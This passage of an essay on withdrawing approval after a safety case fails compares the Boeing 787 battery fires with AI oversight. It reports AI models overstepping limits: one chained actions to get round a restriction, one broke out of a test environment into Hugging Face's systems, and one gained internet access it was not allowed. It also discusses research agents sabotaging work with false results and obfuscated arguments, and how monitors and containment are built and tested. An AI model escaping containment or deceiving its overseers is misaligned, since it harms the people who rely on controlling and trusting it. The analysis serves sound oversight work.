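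Nobody knew at that point which part of the argument was wrong. While the planes were grounded, NTSB chair Deborah Hersman said the failure rate was higher than Boeing had predicted, according to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*. IFSEC Insider's *Dreamliner Lithium Battery Fire Cause Still Unknown* describes an interim NTSB report that did not explain the fire, despite more than 500 pages of accompanying analyses and interviews.

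In April 2013 the FAA let the planes return to service with a modified battery system. Boeing had added insulation between the cells, narrowed the voltage range, and tightened manufacturing checks, which dealt with several possible causes. It had also put each battery inside a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas out of the plane if the battery failed.

Boeing's original safety case depended on a battery hardly ever failing, which nobody could believe any more. The enclosure let Boeing argue mainly that a failed battery couldn't harm the plane. Engineers could test that by making a battery fail inside the enclosure, without knowing what had caused the earlier failures.

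In January 2014 a battery failed on a 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo, which tested the enclosure in service. JCAB, Japan's civil aviation regulator, found brown residue around the external vent and no damage next to the enclosure. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) counted this as the third battery failure in less than 250,000 flight hours, at least 120 times the predicted rate. If the FAA had let the planes fly again because Boeing had promised more reliable cells, this failure would have refuted the safety case again.

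### What the investigators eventually found

The final reports came out in late 2014. Both investigations found that the weak point in Boeing's argument was its second part, the claim that a short circuit would stay in one cell. In both incidents, it had spread to the other cells.

Japanese investigators traced the mistake to the nail test. On the plane, a ground wire connects the battery's case to the airframe. The original test left out this wire, and the failure did not spread, but it did spread when investigators repeated the test with the wire attached. The overheated cell can swell and touch the metal around it, and the ground wire then lets large currents flow through the case. The argument had a hidden lemma, that a battery on a test bench behaves like one on a plane. GS Yuasa had run the test correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the recorded results would have passed it.

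The failure-rate estimate had a similar problem. To show with 95% confidence that batteries fail less than once in 10 million hours, engineers need about 30 million battery-hours without a failure. The 14,000 industrial cells were equivalent to 1,750 eight-cell batteries, which would have reached that total in two years of continuous use, so there may have been enough data. But as in the pharmacy example, the argument depended on a side-claim, here that industrial and aircraft cells worked under similar conditions. GS Yuasa had not analysed whether they did, and the Japanese board thought the calculation was probably inappropriate.

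AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports another criticism, that Boeing had not considered what would happen if its assumption about short circuits was wrong. Reviewers can ask this about every assumption in a safety case without knowing which are false. Asking it about the 787 might have led Boeing to add the enclosure before the first fire.

Investigators never fully explained why the cells short-circuited. The NTSB found manufacturing defects that could cause a short circuit. The Japanese board thought cold weather might have contributed but said it had not identified the mechanism.

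| Date | Decision | What investigators knew about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2013 | The FAA reviews the design and lets the planes fly | One battery had burned, for unknown reasons |
| 16 January 2013 | The FAA stops flights | The predicted rate was almost certainly wrong, for unknown reasons |
| April 2013 | The FAA allows flights with the enclosure | A short circuit could spread between cells, but nobody could say what caused it |
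| September to December 2014 | Final reports | The nail test had misled Boeing, but the cause of the short circuits was still unknown |

An overseer who withdrew approval only after locating the flaw in Boeing's argument might have let the original batteries fly for another 20 months.

### A safety case that relies on debate

Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a safety case might look like for an AI system trained by debate. Their example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument that it won't do so rests on four claims:

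1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
4. The work it does can tolerate some errors.

Claim 2 of the argument depends on obfuscated arguments being absent, or at least rare. An agent that can win with them can be very good at debate and still be dishonest, and its record of wins would not reveal its dishonesty.

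Better debate rules change the assumption the developer has to make but don't remove the need for one. A developer who used prover-estimator debate would also have to claim that the agent's research questions have stable arguments for their true answers. Buhl and colleagues call their whole argument "not strong with current techniques" and present it mainly as a guide to the research that would strengthen it.

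Suppose the company relies on such a case anyway, and claim 4 allows 1 false result in 100. The company then repeats 200 of the agent's experiments and finds 8 false conclusions. At the allowed rate, it would expect 2, and the chance of 8 or more would be only about 0.1%. Critics had examined the reasoning behind all 8 and found nothing wrong.

To help find out which claim failed, the company can rerun those eight debates and tell the critic that the conclusion is false. If the critic now finds the flaws easily, it wasn't trying hard enough before, which counts against claim 1. If it still can't find them, the arguments may be obfuscated, which counts against claim 2. The company should also ask an earlier copy of the agent the same questions. If that copy gets them right, the agent probably became less honest during deployment, contrary to claim 3. These tests could take weeks, and some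 may be inconclusive, but the rate of false results is already high enough for the company to stop relying on the agent's unchecked conclusions.

Feakins and colleagues (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise alignment safety cases for departing from the engineering practice they borrow from. Engineers in older industries use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but much alignment work produces a justification at deployment instead. A case written only to get permission to deploy may give reviewers little idea which claim to reopen when something goes wrong.

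### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

AI companies have begun to face these decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI described an incident in which a long-running model got round a restriction through a series of actions. Each would have looked acceptable to someone approving it separately, but nobody would have approved the outcome. Checks on single steps had missed a flaw in how the steps combined. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to consider whole sequences of actions.

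The same month, an internal research model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and tightened its rules. Fortune (2026) reports that staff must immediately pause a run if monitoring raises an alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff therefore have to explain the alert only if they want to continue the run.

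On 20 September an agent in a training run gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) blames a failed kill switch. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

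When OpenAI paused training, it knew which claim was false, because monitoring had recorded a model reaching the internet from an environment meant to prevent this. It used the pause to investigate the cause. Public accounts don't make clear whether engineers had located the failed assumption on the first day, but OpenAI had identified the specific gap in its incident report by the time news of the pause spread about a week later. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had added blocks in two independent layers.

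This problem was much easier than the 787's, because a battery fire destroys some of the evidence of how it started, whereas OpenAI had a record of what the agent did. The failure also contradicted a specific sub-claim about containment, not just a prediction about the whole system. The pause is therefore a good example of a company stopping quickly and repairing a flaw it had found, but it is little evidence of what a company would do if it couldn't find the flaw.

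OpenAI did commit to a condition for restarting. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. As with the 787, this condition requires safeguards but not a complete explanation. OpenAI could close the gap without establishing why the agent had used it.

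OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, since each new level of capability brings its own complications.

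OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. As 日本時事新聞 explains, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the argument for safety changes between stages. In research, the argument rests mostly on containment and monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model outside its sandbox, the argument depends more on how the model behaves. Evidence that a model ignores its instructions therefore weakens the case for release more than the case for further research in isolation.

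OpenAI also replaced the weakest part of the September response. A central system now stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's code has no way to stop it. If the central system fails, the output of frontier models also stops.

### Whether an unexplained failure is enough to withdraw approval

The practical argument for withdrawing approval without identifying the flaw in the safety case is that reviewers often can't find it. Developers know their systems better, have the logs, and control who can run further tests. They would have little reason to help look for the flaw if approval continued until a reviewer found it, so withdrawing approval gives them a strong incentive to help.

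When OpenAI withheld a new model that had fallen short in its safety tests, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell such a car. A buyer can refuse the car without knowing why its brakes fail.

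The opposing worry is that every complicated system produces odd results that nobody can explain. If any one of these results can stop work, so can a rival's dubious complaint or a monitor with a badly set threshold. Developers would then have a reason to look less hard for anomalies, which would make everyone less safe.

How serious this is depends on the number of false alarms and how much training time each pause loses. Suppose a company's monitors raise 1,000 alerts a year, of which 10 are real, and staff can clear 95% of the false ones within half an hour. A rule like OpenAI's leads to about 60 pauses, 50 of them unnecessary. If each unnecessary pause lasts four hours, the company loses 200 hours of training, spread over all its runs. If it instead let runs continue while staff spent three days finding each cause, real failures would continue for 30 days in total. The lost training looks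 minor by comparison. But if staff could clear only half the false alarms, there would be about 500 pauses, and staff would be under great pressure to dismiss alerts without investigating them properly.

The more harm or disruption stopping an activity would cause, the stronger the evidence for stopping it should be. Half an hour of uncertainty may be enough to interrupt a training run that can restart from a saved copy. Grounding an airline's planes strands passengers, and the FAA waited for a second failure before doing so. Switching off a system that a hospital uses to treat patients could kill someone, so it would need stronger evidence or a safe substitute.

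Companies that make this decision alone have conflicts of interest. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also says OpenAI will slow or stop systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. But without agreed standards, OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to withhold the model and said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

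Aviation also has investigators who don't work for the manufacturer or the regulator, which is how the public learned about the ground wire. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that AI has no reliable equivalent. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited. Without independent investigators, nobody outside the companies can count how many unexplained failures turned out to be harmless, which also makes the dispute hard to settle with data.

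### Suspending, restricting and rejecting

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the withdrawal of approval as a single decision. An overseer has at least three options, and they call for different amounts of evidence:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend use | The main claim has become too doubtful to act on, even if nobody knows why | Evidence that the refutation was wrong, a repair, or a safeguard that makes the failure harmless |
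| Restrict use | A narrower claim survives the refutation | Evidence that supports the wider claim again |
| Reject permanently | The overseer has good reason to think no repair will make the system acceptable | Normally nothing short of a new design |

The pharmacy could suspend its assistant as soon as the hospitals' reports looked credible. If it confirmed that both customers had asked about doses, it could restart the assistant for questions about opening hours and stock. Rejecting the assistant permanently would make little sense, because once the pharmacy finds the flaw, it can send a pharmacist any answer that mentions a dose without a number.

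It also matters whether the overseer is rejecting an argument or a system. The FAA never went back to relying on Boeing's original estimate, but it approved the same aircraft based on a new argument. An overseer can also lift a suspension without changing anything if they find that the refutation was mistaken.

A suspension with no stated end condition can become a permanent rejection that nobody decided on, or can end when people lose patience. The easiest wrong way to end a suspension is to train the system until it passes the test it failed. Barez warns that this may not fix the underlying problem and asks for evidence that the improvement holds in other situations. For example, if eight false research results led to a suspension, the company should test the retrained agent on new experiments rather than the same 200.

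Resuming with containment, as the FAA allowed, means the original failure doesn't have to be explained first, but only if the containment works whatever the cause. This is harder to show for AI. A 787 battery can't learn about its enclosure, so an enclosure that survives the most severe failure engineers can produce will probably survive others like it. An AI agent may try many ways around a barrier, and a more capable agent may find one that the last agent missed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone couldn't contain its strongest models. It now has several of them attack the barriers continually, in addition to monitoring every frontier model. Such a test supports the containment claim only for models about as capable as the attackers, so the overseer has to ask for a new test whenever a stronger model is deployed behind the barriers.
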